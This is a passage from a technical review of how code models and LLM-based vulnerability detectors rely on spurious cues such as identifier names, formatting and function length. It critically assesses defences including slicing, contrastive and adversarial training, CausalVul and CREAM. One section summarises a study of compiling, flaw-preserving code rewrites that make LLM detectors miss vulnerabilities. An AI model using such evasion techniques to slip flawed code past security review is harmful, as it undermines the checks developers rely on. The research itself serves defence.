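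Oddly, a model trained only on formatted code did 15 points better on unformatted code. The layout of the original test functions must still have helped it, perhaps because Big-Vul's unindented vulnerable functions were unlike the code it was trained on.

Discarding the layout altogether made the score the same in all four formatting styles, as intended, and obfuscation reduced it less than it did for the other two versions. But the token version was less accurate than the formatted one on ordinary code, and for CodeT5+ this method raised the combined score only from 59.1% to 59.8%, compared with 65.4% for uniform formatting. Imgrund and colleagues suspect this is because code without line breaks looks too different from the code the networks were pretrained on.

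On vulnerabilities from Chromium and Debian, the original LineVul did no better than guessing, while the token version reached 55% and the formatted version 64%. Removing a layout shortcut therefore helped on other data too. The formatted version still depended on names, since obfuscation, which changes names among other things, lowered its score by about 11 points. Replacing names with placeholders would prevent the model from using them, but Gao and colleagues found that this reduces performance in function naming.

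### Slicing away irrelevant code

Program slicing goes further and removes whole statements. A slice contains only the statements that can affect a chosen point in the program, such as a call that writes to a buffer. *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to write queries over a code property graph, which combines a program's syntax tree with its control and data flow. The queries find possible paths from a risky input to a risky operation. The system then collects the variables on those paths and everything that influences them. A second language model receives only this slice and classifies it as vulnerable or safe.

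Slicing removed 68% of the code in PrimeVul and 91% in ReposVul, a dataset whose samples span several functions or files. It removes comments and unrelated statements, and with them most of the length differences that Bian and colleagues found highly predictive. Without slicing, the classifier's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 48.8% on PrimeVul and from 60.2% to 50.8% on SVEN, a smaller set of manually checked security fixes. The comparison favours slicing because Lekssays and colleagues had trained the classifier on slices. To measure the benefit properly, they would have to train a second classifier on complete code.

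Their robustness test has a similar gap. They applied four of Risse and Böhme's transformations after slicing the programs, so the inserted dead code never went through the step that might have removed it. On PrimeVul, the dead code lowered recall, the share of vulnerabilities found, from 45% to 32.5%. Slicing also keeps identifier names, and replacing parameter names with random ones lowered recall on SVEN from 95.3% to 69.8%.

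The quality of a slice depends on the query used to produce it. Three security experts examined 25 cases that the system classified correctly and judged that the query matched the vulnerability in 76% of them. In the other 24%, the classifier gave the right answer for a slice that may not have contained the evidence for it.

### Pulling equivalent programs together

Augmentation rewards a model for giving both versions of a program the right label. A contrastive loss also acts on the internal vectors, by pulling the vectors of equivalent programs together and pushing those of different programs apart. For a program i with equivalent versions P(i), a common form is

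Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)],

where p runs over P(i), j runs over all other programs in the batch, s is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes them. Suppose a program has a similarity of 0.9 to its renamed copy and 0.5 to each of two unrelated programs. With τ = 0.1, the loss is only 0.04. If the unrelated programs also have a similarity of 0.9, it rises to 1.10.

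He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, applied this loss to CodeBERT and three related networks. They continued pretraining the networks on Java and Python functions, along with copies rewritten by one of six operations, such as renaming all variables, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or swapping the branches of a condition. In addition to using the contrastive loss, they trained the networks to predict hidden tokens in both versions.

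The test programs underwent all six operations together. One task was clone detection, where a network has to find other programs that solve the same problem. The table gives CodeBERT's scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Original code | Rewritten code | Rewritten, after training without the contrastive loss | Rewritten, after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java250 | 77.3 | 51.2 | 56.1 | 59.3 |
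| Python800 | 83.7 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 70.6 |
| C++1400 | 56.2 | 25.6 | 28.5 | 31.4 |
| POJ104 | 85.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 62.0 |

The full method improved every score on rewritten code, even in C and C++, which the additional training did not include. But across all four networks, it recovered a median of only 29.6% of the drop in score caused by rewriting in clone detection, and 8.7% in classifying programs by the problem they solve.

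CodeBERT gained an average of 7.1 points in the table, and 3.9 of those came from exposure to rewritten code and additional training, without the contrastive loss that He and colleagues call the main source of the gains. Clone detection also favours the method because the task ranks programs by cosine similarity, the quantity the loss trains. Each result comes from a single run, and He and colleagues claim robustness only to the kinds of rewrites they used. They did not test whether adding the same rewrites during fine-tuning would have worked as well.

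### Generated code has to change consistently

Renaming a variable should not change a classifier's answer, but it should change a code-completion model's output. If the loop variable `i` is renamed `b` in the first half of a function, the model has to use `b` in the second half. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted robust training to this requirement in *CodeFort*. They fine-tuned three CodeGen models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters, all far weaker than current models.

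Their robust pass rate is based on the worst result over ten altered versions of each prompt, with changes to the description, the function's name, the syntax or the formatting. Averaged over the three models, the rate was 14.79% after ordinary fine-tuning and 21.74% with their method. Plain augmentation, which replaced a quarter of the training examples with altered ones, reached 20.5%, so it accounts for more than four fifths of the gain. The pass rate on unaltered prompts fell by less than a percentage point.

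The rest came from several additions, which Zhang and colleagues tested separately on the smallest model. That model's robust pass rate was 7.52% after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.64% with plain augmentation.

- Masking leaves inserted typos and dead code out of the loss, so that the model learns to cope with them without learning to write them. It raised the rate to 11.10%.
- Batch augmentation keeps the original example next to its altered copy instead of replacing it. It helped slightly when the share of altered code was the same.
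- Logit pairing penalises differences between the predictions for the two versions wherever the alteration left the tokens unchanged. Added to masked batch augmentation, it raised the rate from 11.01% to 11.48%.
- A variant of logit pairing that hides some of the names added about 0.2 points in a separate comparison.
- A contrastive loss on whole programs achieved almost nothing. Alone, it raised the rate from 7.52% to 7.79%.

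The last result differs from what He and colleagues found, but the tasks differ too. A model that writes code has to choose the right next token, and a similar summary vector for the whole program doesn't guarantee that it will.

The largest improvement was on syntax changes, such as renamed variables, where the 6-billion-parameter model's robust pass rate rose from 2.6% to 27.7%. Plain augmentation produced almost all of this gain. However, the changes used in training and testing came from the same toolkit, a situation in which Risse and Böhme also found that augmentation works.

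### Training on worst-case rewrites

Random changes are often too mild to teach a model much. In the earlier calculation for `av_fft_init`, random names give a loss of only 0.31, compared with 1.47 for names from harmless functions. Adversarial training looks for the harmful versions and minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max L(f(r(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where the maximum is over all permitted rewrites r of program xᵢ. Ordinary augmentation would put a random r in place of the maximum. No search can examine every rewrite, so in practice the model trains against the worst ones that the search happens to find.

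*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes adversarial training as the main defence against such rewrites, but notes that the more varied the rewrites are, the greater the risk that one of them changes what the program does. Even one of He and colleagues' milder operations has this problem. In Python, replacing `x += e` with `x = x + e` makes no difference for numbers. If `x` is a list, however, the original statement changes the list itself, while the replacement creates a new list and leaves any other variable that refers to the old one without the update.

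*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) tests how well six language models used as vulnerability detectors withstand optimised rewrites of code. The test uses 5,000 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, Big-Vul and DiverseVul, and five kinds of rewrites designed to keep the code compiling and the flaw in place. The paper defines complete resistance as the share of correctly detected vulnerabilities that a model still reports under all five. None of the six detectors is among the strongest models of late 2026.

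| Detector | Vulnerabilities found in original code | Resistance to rewrites optimised on another model | Resistance to rewrites optimised on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 0.32% | 0.13% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 5.00% | 0.12% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0% | 12.28% | 9.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22.4% | 0.62% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 13.00% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 55.96% | not tested |

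GPT-5-mini was by far the most resistant, but it also flagged 54% of harmless functions as vulnerable. A model that called everything vulnerable would have a complete resistance of 100%, so the measure means little without the false alarm rate. CodeAstra's false alarm rate was 70%, which puts its balanced accuracy at about 50% even on unaltered code.

Sun and colleagues then tried three defences. Removing comments and preprocessor directives before prediction, a form of normalisation, completely blocked three of the five kinds of rewrites and had no effect on the other two. It also changed the predictions on unaltered code, where Llama found 1,685 vulnerabilities instead of 1,552. Taking a majority vote over five randomly renamed versions of each program lowered the success rate of one kind of rewrite by only 1.6 to 8.9 percentage points. Each version changed at most two names, so many misleading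 names may have remained.

For adversarial training, they fine-tuned Llama on examples of all five kinds and then optimised new rewrites against the fine-tuned model. Complete resistance rose from 0.13% to 3.88%, while the share of vulnerabilities found in unaltered code fell from 31.0% to 24.7%. The number of functions the model detected under every rewrite rose from 2 to 48, out of 5,000.

The training did protect the model against some kinds of rewrites. The success rate fell to almost zero for two kinds, from 65% to 17% for a third, and from 87% to 68% for a fourth. For the fifth, it rose from 43% to 90%, far more than the variation of about 11 points between repeated attacks of this kind on the original model. Training against the other cues may have made the model rely more on the cue that this rewrite exploits.

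## Can averaging over names and API calls cancel their influence?

Rahman and colleagues considered randomising names in the training data but decided that retraining large networks this way would take too long. Their method, CausalVul, is meant to achieve the same result at prediction time. It pairs the function under test with many other functions with different names and API calls (calls to library functions), and averages the predictions. If averaging completely cancelled the influence of names and API calls, an adversarial rewrite that changed only those would not change the prediction.

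### How CausalVul makes a prediction

CausalVul uses a small two-layer classifier to predict whether a function x is vulnerable from two sets of numbers, R and M. R represents x and comes from the last layer of CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT or UniXcoder. M represents a different function x′, the companion, and comes from the fourth of the network's twelve layers. Early layers tend to capture simple features, so Rahman and colleagues expect M to contain the names and API calls.

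During training, the companion always has the same label as x. Rahman and colleagues tried six ways of choosing it, using the names and calls that their earlier experiments had linked to one class or the other:

- Var1 takes the training function that shares the most such variable names with x.
- Var2 takes a random function and gives some of its variables the names used in x.
- API1 takes the function that shares the most such API calls with x.
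- API2 takes a random function and inserts calls from x as code that never runs.
- API3 also inserts calls into a random function, but chooses them from the most frequent ones in the training data, whether or not x contains them.
- Var+API chooses a companion as in Var1 and inserts calls as in API3.

The classifier should then learn to read names and calls from M and everything else from R. To judge a new function, CausalVul computes its R once, draws 40 companions at random from the training set regardless of their labels, and averages the 40 probabilities:

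P(y|do(X = x)) ≈ (1/40) Σᵢ P(y|R = r, M = mᵢ).

This has the form of the backdoor formula, with M as the confounder and equal weights for all companions.

The made-up log-odds used earlier for `av_fft_init` can illustrate the effect of averaging. In that example, the code contributed +1, the original names +2, and the names from harmless functions −2.2. Suppose that half of the companions contribute +2 through M and the other half contribute −2.

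| What R contains | Companions with +2 | Companions with −2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Code and original names | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Code and names from harmless functions | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

If R contains no information about the names, the average is 0.61 both before and after the renaming, as intended. If R does contain such information, the average falls from 0.86 to 0.36, which is less than the original fall from 0.95 to 0.23 but still enough to change the prediction. The averaging only varies the companions' names, so it can't cancel what the classifier learns from R about the names in x.

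### Results on original and altered code

On unaltered code, CausalVul did slightly better than the ordinary networks in most settings. CodeBERT's F1 score on Devign rose from 0.61 to between 0.63 and 0.66, depending on how the companions were chosen. UniXcoder's highest score was 0.68, up from 0.64. On Big-Vul, no network gained more than 0.03. GraphCodeBERT's score on Devign fell from 0.63 to 0.62 with API1, although Rahman and colleagues write that CausalVul outperforms the ordinary networks in all settings.

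They were surprised by the gains, because a model that gives up a shortcut should do worse on data where the shortcut works. They attribute the gains to CausalVul learning more of the causal signals, which made up for losing the shortcut. But the gains on Devign are hard to interpret, because labelling every function vulnerable would give an F1 of about 0.63.

The altered code is a more direct test. For each network, Rahman and colleagues used the misleading names or calls that had lowered its score the most. The table gives F1 on original code and then on altered code, with Var1 for names and API3 for calls.

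| Network and dataset | Names, ordinary | Names, CausalVul | Calls, ordinary | Calls, CausalVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Devign | 0.61 → 0.52 | 0.65 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Devign | 0.63 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.63 → 0.47 | 0.65 → 0.52 |
| UniXcoder, Devign | 0.64 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.64 → 0.35 | 0.68 → 0.57 |
| CodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.38 → 0.22 | 0.40 → 0.23 | 0.38 → 0.10 | 0.40 → 0.10 |
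| GraphCodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.38 → 0.26 | 0.38 → 0.28 | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.38 → 0.09 |
| UniXcoder, Big-Vul | 0.39 → 0.19 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.39 → 0.09 | 0.40 → 0.13 |

CausalVul's best result was with UniXcoder on Devign, where it reduced the drop in F1 from misleading calls from 0.29 to 0.11. On Big-Vul, it barely changed the drop. Averaged over the three networks, misleading names lowered F1 by 0.16 without CausalVul and 0.15 with it, and misleading calls lowered it by 0.29 in both cases. Names and calls therefore still had a large influence, although Risse and colleagues describe CausalVul as disabling the use of spurious names when the model makes predictions.

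Other ways of choosing companions sometimes lowered scores. With misleading calls on Devign, GraphCodeBERT scored 0.47 without CausalVul, 0.35 with API1 and 0.39 with API2. Rahman and colleagues don't discuss these two results.

When the researchers changed names and calls together, Var+API raised UniXcoder's score on Devign from 0.22 to 0.31 and GraphCodeBERT's from 0.45 to 0.54. They also reported a rise from 0.52 to 0.55 for CodeBERT. However, in their earlier experiment the same change had lowered ordinary CodeBERT's score to 0.33, so either the 0.52 or the 0.33 is probably a mistake.

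A detector that flagged every function as vulnerable would score higher than all the results on altered Devign code. On Big-Vul, it would score about 0.11, close to the networks' scores with misleading calls. At this level, a higher F1 may only mean that a network flags more functions. Rahman and colleagues plot the predicted probabilities for Devign's vulnerable functions and find that CausalVul raises them. The plot doesn't include the harmless functions, whose probabilities may have risen too.

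### Do names and calls block the backdoor paths?

In CausalVul's causal graph, the environment E distinguishes the training data from the code the model is later used on. E influences U, a set of unrecorded factors such as the developers' expertise, their coding style and the type of application. U influences both the code X and the label Y, which creates a backdoor path between them. Rahman and colleagues want to block this path by averaging over variable names, M₁, and API calls, M₂.

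The formula requires that M₁ and M₂ are not effects of X. Rahman and colleagues write that names and calls "influence the code", but in the next sentence they say they add edges from "X to M1 and M2". If the arrows run from the code to the names and calls, the formula doesn't apply. Averaging over them would also leave the path through U open.

If the arrows run the other way, names and calls can block the path, but only if U affects the code solely through them. That is implausible given how Rahman and colleagues define U. Coding style includes formatting, and inexperienced developers may write longer functions as well as choose different names. Both formatting and length predict the label in these datasets.

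The adjusted probability may also change in a new environment. Rahman and colleagues' graph keeps a path from E through U to Y after someone sets the code by hand, so the relation between code and label can still depend on E, although they argue that it no longer does. In the example with projects A and B, the adjustment removed the misleading effect of `ctx`, but the adjusted risk of 35% was wrong for the new project C, where the true risk was 10%.

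The formula also assumes positivity, which the survey *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (2023) lists among its conditions. Here, positivity means that every program has some chance of occurring with every set of names. But a program's text includes its names, so the text of `av_fft_init` can never occur with another function's names. The data therefore can't provide the probability P(Y|X = x, M = m) for any names m except the program's own.

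*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) discusses a similar difficulty with ordinary text. To measure how politeness affects a reader's response, one might want to hold the rest of the text fixed, but the full text determines whether it is polite. The paper learns a representation that keeps enough of the text to account for confounding but discards enough that both tones remain possible. CausalVul also replaces the program with a representation, R, but nothing forces R to discard the names.

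The formula weights each combination by P(M₁)P(M₂), as if variable names and API calls were independent. CausalVul takes both from the same companion, a smaller mismatch with the formula, so it averages over combinations that occur together in real functions. This is more sensible, since a function that calls `malloc` is more likely to have a variable called `size`.

### The original method for images

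CausalVul adapts an algorithm that Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, developed for images. In one of their datasets, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can classify a bird by its background. Mao and colleagues divide an image into causal factors Z, such as the shape of the bird, and spurious factors W, such as the background. They then average over backgrounds while keeping the shape fixed:

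P(y|do(x)) = Σ_w P(y|z, w) P(w).

This resolves an ambiguity in CausalVul's graph, which treats the whole program as X even though names and calls are part of the program. The equivalent for code would be to keep the program's logic fixed and average over its names.

Nobody observes Z and W separately, however. Mao and colleagues prove that images and labels alone can't determine the causal effect, because causal models that produce the same data can imply different effects. They therefore add three assumptions. The image must divide into Z and W as their graph describes, and the representation R must retain everything about Z. When the classifier receives R from one image together with a second image, it must also predict the correct label for an image with the first one's shape and the second one's background.

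The last assumption covers most of what the method is supposed to achieve, since a classifier that satisfies it already ignores the background in R. Mao and colleagues argue that training will produce such a classifier because the companion image already supplies the background, so learning it again from R would not lower the loss, and a small classifier has no spare capacity. They also cut the companion image into scattered patches, which destroys the shape of the bird. In CausalVul, by contrast, four transformer layers process the companion function in its original order, so M may contain some of the function's logic as well as its names and calls.

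Rahman and colleagues point out that working with code has an advantage because names and calls are discrete, so researchers can identify the misleading ones and choose companions that share them. Mao and colleagues instead chose companions at random from the same category, without targeting particular features.

Mao and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of averaging from the effect of training. The table gives percent accuracy after the relation between backgrounds and labels changed. The coloured digits have ten classes, and the bird score is accuracy on the worst-performing group.

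| Method | Coloured digits | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.3 | 52.0 |
| New training, one companion | 38.8 | 71.6 |
| New training, average over many companions | 51.4 | 77.9 |

Averaging accounts for 12.6 of the 43.1 points gained on digits and 6.3 of the 25.9 gained on birds, so most of the improvement came from the new classifier and its training. When the backgrounds matched those in the training data, the method lowered accuracy on digits from 99.5% to 82.9%, as one would expect if the model had stopped using a helpful shortcut. CausalVul's scores on unaltered code mostly rose, so they provide no similar evidence that it stopped using one.

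Other researchers have noticed that the confounder is often unavailable. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) says that backdoor adjustment can't remove the confounding if the confounder can't be observed. The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) also says the formula is hard to apply directly when the causal part of the input is unobserved. A common response is to let the network learn a substitute for the confounder, as *CausalVAD* (2026), a method for self-driving cars, still does. Whether the formula works then depends on how well the substitute captures the confounder, which the formula can't guarantee.

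### Why R can keep the shortcut

CausalVul's training doesn't penalise the classifier for using names or calls in R. API3 is the clearest case because its companion is a random function with the same label as x, plus some inserted calls. Once the label is known, such a companion provides no further information about x. The best possible classifier would therefore add up the evidence from R and M:

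log-odds(vulnerable | r, m) = log[π/(1 − π)] + log[p(r|1)/p(r|0)] + log[p(m|1)/p(m|0)].

Here π is the share of vulnerable functions, and p(r|1) and p(r|0) measure how common the representation r is among vulnerable and harmless functions. The middle term contains all the evidence in R, including the names and calls in x. Averaging over a fixed set of companions changes the probabilities but ranks the functions by risk in the same order as R alone.

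With such a classifier, API3 could change how many functions the model reports as vulnerable but could not remove a shortcut. Real classifiers are not trained perfectly, and the label information in M may lead them to learn less from R. Still, the calculation shows that averaging does not guarantee that a shortcut is removed, even with a perfectly trained classifier. API3 produced the largest gain on misleading calls, but interpreting that gain requires knowing how well the model still ranked vulnerable functions above harmless ones, which F1 at a single threshold doesn't show.

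In the settings that choose companions with the same names or calls as x, that information appears in both R and M. The classifier could achieve the same loss by taking it from M, from R, or partly from each. Rahman and colleagues hope it will use M and ignore the information in R, but the outcome depends on the network and the details of training. This may be why API1 and API2 helped UniXcoder but harmed GraphCodeBERT.

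Training always pairs a vulnerable function with a vulnerable companion, but at prediction time the companions come from both classes. In Big-Vul, only about two of the 40 companions would be vulnerable on average. The classifier therefore has to classify a vulnerable function mostly from pairs with harmless companions, which never occur in training.

### What the ablations compare

To measure what averaging contributes, Rahman and colleagues compared the average over 40 companions with a single prediction that used the test function as its own companion. They report that, on altered code with Var+API, averaging gave more confident predictions in the right direction for both classes. They show this only in plots of predicted probabilities, without F1 scores.

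The plots suggest that averaging helps, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit. Using an altered function as its own companion gives the classifier the misleading names and calls twice, once through R and once through M. Averaging replaces the second set with names and calls from random functions, so some of the benefit may come from undoing harm that the extra input caused. A fairer comparison would use the same network trained without M.

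Bian and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind for function length. Their method, CFVul, gives the classifier length as a separate input and, at prediction time, averages over a fixed set of typical lengths. They liken this to CausalVul. CFVul also trains on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, with a loss that is lower when the model gives the vulnerable function the higher probability. The table gives the share of PrimeVul test pairs that each version of the model ranked correctly, and the rank correlation between length and predicted probability among harmless functions. A correlation of 0 would mean the predicted probability did not tend to rise or fall with length.

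| Version of CFVul | Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Actual length as input | 39.4% | 0.88 |
| Average over typical lengths | 59.4% | 0.67 |
| No separate length input | 58.1% | 0.83 |
| Average over typical lengths, no pair loss | 39.0% | 0.70 |

Averaging adds 20 percentage points between the first two rows, which use the same trained network. Most of that gain comes from removing a dependence on length that the separate length input had introduced, since a network that never had this input does almost as well on the pairs. Without the pair loss, averaging leaves the model at 39.0%, so training on pairs was necessary for the improvement.

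The separate input helped somewhat. The correlation with length was lower after averaging than in the network without the input, which suggests that some of the length information had moved out of the code representation. But much of it remained. When Bian and colleagues added unrelated comments to vulnerable functions to make them as long as their repaired versions, the predicted probability rose in about 74% of cases, compared with 98% for ordinary CodeBERT and about 50% expected if length had no influence.

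Length is easier to handle than names because a single number describes it completely. If the code representation still encodes the length after averaging, it probably still encodes many names and calls in CausalVul, where M describes them much less precisely. Giving up part of the length shortcut also lowered F1, from 0.229 with the actual length to 0.193 with the average.

Rahman and colleagues also varied the layer that supplies M. They chose the fourth because it gave the best results, although their argument that early layers contain the simple features would also support using any of the first three. With those layers, UniXcoder scored between 0.56 and 0.57 on unaltered Devign code, well below the ordinary network's 0.64. With the fourth, it scored 0.66. The choice of layer hardly mattered for CodeBERT or on Big-Vul. So at least for UniXcoder on Devign, the gain depends on a choice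 that the causal argument doesn't explain.

### The authors' defence and a second test

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes R has learned the causal features, and say they are "not sure if that's the case". They defend the method by its results. After training each model three times with different random seeds, they report that the improvements are statistically significant and appear in all settings, but the two falls for GraphCodeBERT contradict the claim about all settings. They also count the altered functions that the ordinary network misclassified and CausalVul classified correctly, which number between 255 and 368 on Devign and between 93 and 205 on Big-Vul. They don't count the functions for which the reverse happened, so the net improvement can't be calculated from these numbers.

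*UntrustVul* (2025) retested CausalVul with the same three networks and the same training and test split of Big-Vul. F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.39 for GraphCodeBERT and from 0.39 to 0.40 for UniXcoder. Over all the datasets in that comparison, the gain was statistically significant. If the networks had begun to rely on the causes of the vulnerability, one would expect their attention to the vulnerable lines to increase, but it did not increase significantly. Attention is a weak guide to what a model uses, so this is only modest evidence against the causal explanation. The comparison did not include misleading names or calls, so the results on altered code still lack an independent test.

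*UntrustVul* then used the same causal algorithm with different companions, inserting lines that its own analysis had classified as irrelevant to the vulnerability instead of names or API calls. This raised F1 on Big-Vul to between 0.40 and 0.41 and significantly improved the overlap between attention and vulnerable lines. This suggests that the choice of companions matters, and that names and API calls are not the only shortcuts worth targeting.

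Neither study compared CausalVul with ordinary data augmentation. Rahman and colleagues objected to augmentation because of the training time, but CausalVul also trains for up to ten passes over the data and processes a companion with every function. Risse and Böhme retrained the same three networks on transformed code, so the comparison would have been feasible.

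## Can the misleading effect of names be subtracted at prediction time?

CausalVul tries to cancel the influence of names by averaging over many of them. CREAM (Gao and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates what a network would predict from the names alone and subtracts part of that estimate from the network's prediction. This is meant to remove the direct effect of names but keep the indirect effect they have in combination with the rest of the code. An earlier version, CARBON (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022), contains the derivation and the experiments.

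### Three inputs, one network

CREAM turns each program into three inputs: the names, the code without the names, and the whole program. For C and C++, it finds the names by parsing the code and collecting the identifiers, except for the names of called functions. Those function names stay in the second input, so CREAM doesn't address shortcuts that rely on library calls.

A single network reads all three inputs, with the same parameters each time, and gives every possible answer a score. Z_t is the score from the names, Z_f the score from the code without names, and Z_k the score from the whole program. Training minimises the sum of three cross-entropy losses,

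L = L_t + L_f + L_r.

L_t trains the network to find the right answer from the names alone, and L_f trains it to find the answer from the code without names. L_r applies to Z_k for the first 10% of training and to the average (Z_f + Z_k + Z_t)/3 after that. Gao and colleagues delay the averaging so that the network first learns to handle each input separately.

At prediction time, the average stands for the total effect of the program. To estimate the direct effect of the names, CREAM keeps Z_t and replaces the other two scores with a constant u, which is the same for every answer. It then subtracts a share α of the result, where α lies between 0 and 1:

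(Z_f + Z_k + Z_t)/3 − α(u + u + Z_t)/3 = [Z_f + Z_k + (1 − α)Z_t − 2αu]/3.

Neither the constant nor the division by three changes which answer comes first. CREAM therefore chooses the answer with the highest value of

Z_f + Z_k + (1 − α)Z_t.

The subtraction amounts to giving the names-only score less weight. That score counts as much as the other two at α = 0 and not at all at α = 1.

Take the sorting function that a model named "open" after its variable `arr` became `f`. The scores below are invented.

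| | "sort" | "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Code without names, Z_f | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Whole program, Z_k | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Names only, Z_t | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Final score, α = 0 | 3.70 | 4.90 |
| Final score, α = 0.6 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| Final score, α = 1 | 3.50 | 2.50 |

An ordinary network uses only Z_k and predicts "open", while CREAM predicts "sort" once α exceeds about 0.55. But if the network had also learned to associate `f` with "open" when processing whole programs, Z_k might give "open" a score of 3.5. The final scores at α = 1 would then be 3.5 for "sort" and 4.0 for "open", and no permitted value of α would correct the mistake.

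### The original method for questions about images

CREAM adapts a method from visual question answering, where a network answers a question about a picture. If most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, the network can learn to answer "yellow" from the question alone. In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) subtract the direct effect of the question on the answer. They argue that dropping the question-only score would be worse, because the question also supplies useful context, for instance that "what color" calls for a colour.

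Their formula can make that distinction because it combines the scores non-linearly. One version takes the logarithm of σ(Z_q + Z_v + Z_k), where σ is the logistic function and the three scores come from the question, the image and both together. On VQA-CP v2, a benchmark whose typical answers differ between training and test data, this subtraction raised accuracy by 6.2 to 6.8 points over using Z_k alone.

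Because CREAM combines its scores with a plain average, subtracting the whole direct effect gives exactly the same answers as dropping the names-only score. The constant u also has no effect on the ranking, whereas the equivalent choice mattered greatly for Niu and colleagues. One of their models reached 55.1% accuracy when a missing input gave every answer the same score, and 38.1% when it gave scores based on how common each answer was in training. In CREAM, the counterfactual prediction from names alone determines only which score gets less weight.

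The non-linear formula penalises an answer for being the one that the question suggests. Suppose the image supports two answers equally, adding 2 to each, while the question alone gives one answer +3 and the other −3. If missing inputs count as zero, the subtraction leaves 0.04 for the first answer and 1.74 for the second. This penalty helps on VQA-CP because, for a given type of question, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, as *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) shows. It would be a poor rule for code, where a name often suggests the right answer.

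### Results on renamed programs

To test CREAM, Gao and colleagues replaced each identifier in the test programs with a random identifier from the same dataset. The tasks were function naming in six programming languages, defect detection on Devign, and a classification task with 104 programming exercises. The table gives mean F1 for function naming and accuracy for the other two tasks, in percent. CodeNN, NCS, TBCNN and ASTNN are older networks that, unlike CodeBERT, were not pretrained on code.

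| Task and network | Original code, ordinary | Original code, CREAM | Renamed code, ordinary | Renamed code, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function naming, CodeNN | 25.7 | 25.8 | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| Function naming, NCS | 28.5 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 16.9 |
| Function naming, CodeBERT | 40.8 | 40.5 | 17.9 | 26.1 |
| Defect detection, Devign network | 55.8 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 63.5 | 64.1 | 57.2 | 62.0 |
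| Classification, TBCNN | 96.8 | 97.0 | 68.5 | 83.1 |
| Classification, ASTNN | 98.0 | 98.2 | 89.4 | 96.1 |
| Classification, CodeBERT | 98.0 | 98.3 | 95.8 | 97.6 |

CREAM improved every score on renamed code and barely changed the scores on original code. All these networks are small and old by the standards of late 2026, though He and colleagues still consider networks like CodeBERT the practical choice for classification.

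In function naming, renaming lowered CodeBERT's score by 22.9 points, and CREAM recovered 8.2 points, or 36% of the loss. No method could recover the whole loss, because random names remove information as well as adding misleading cues. In the earlier experiment with placeholders, F1 fell by 13% in Java and 30% in Python, which gives a rough idea of how much information is lost. With CREAM, CodeBERT's F1 on renamed code was still 21% below its original score in Java and 81% below in Python. The Java result is fairly close to what one might expect from a model that ignores names. In Python, CREAM raised F1 only from 5.1 to 7.3, compared with 37.6 on original code, so the new names must still have misled the model badly.

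Gao and colleagues report larger gains on small datasets and suggest that networks overfit more to names in them. Their percentage gains for NCS and CodeBERT in JavaScript fit this pattern, but those start from very low scores. CodeBERT's 129% improvement is a rise from 4.6 to 10.5, and its F1 on original JavaScript fell from 29.6 to 27.1. In absolute terms, CodeBERT gained most in PHP, Go and Java (11 to 12 points), less in the smaller Ruby and JavaScript datasets (6 to 7), and least in Python (2), the largest dataset.

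The defect detection result for CodeBERT is stronger. CREAM recovered 4.8 of the 6.2 points lost to renaming. Always answering "not vulnerable" scores 54.1% on this test set. CodeBERT's lead over that baseline was 9.4 points on original code, 3.1 after renaming, and 7.9 after renaming with CREAM. The Devign network remained just below the baseline even with CREAM. All of these results are for random names. Rahman and colleagues found that names chosen from the opposite class do much more damage, and *CARBON* does not test those.

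### Which part of CREAM helps?

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of CREAM one at a time, using CodeBERT for function naming in PHP. The table gives the scores on renamed code.

| Version | Function naming, F1 | Defect detection, accuracy | Classification, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CodeBERT | 23.43 | 57.24 | 95.76 |
| Full CREAM | 35.80 | 62.01 | 97.56 |
| No subtraction (α = 0) | 31.26 | 61.31 | 97.18 |
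| No names-only loss L_t | 36.68 | 61.42 | 98.02 |
| No loss L_f on code without names | 32.80 | 58.38 | 89.90 |
| Neither L_t nor L_f | 34.52 | 59.08 | 96.81 |

Without the subtraction, function naming still improves from 23.43 to 31.26, which is 63% of the full gain. The shares are 85% for defect detection and 79% for classification. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) concludes that counterfactual inference improves robustness. However, the subtraction provides the smaller part of the improvement in all three tasks.

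Some of the remaining gain may come from averaging rather than training. At α = 0 the network still averages three scores, and renaming a variable can't affect Z_f because its input contains no variable names. Results for Z_f or Z_k alone would settle this, but *CARBON* doesn't report them.

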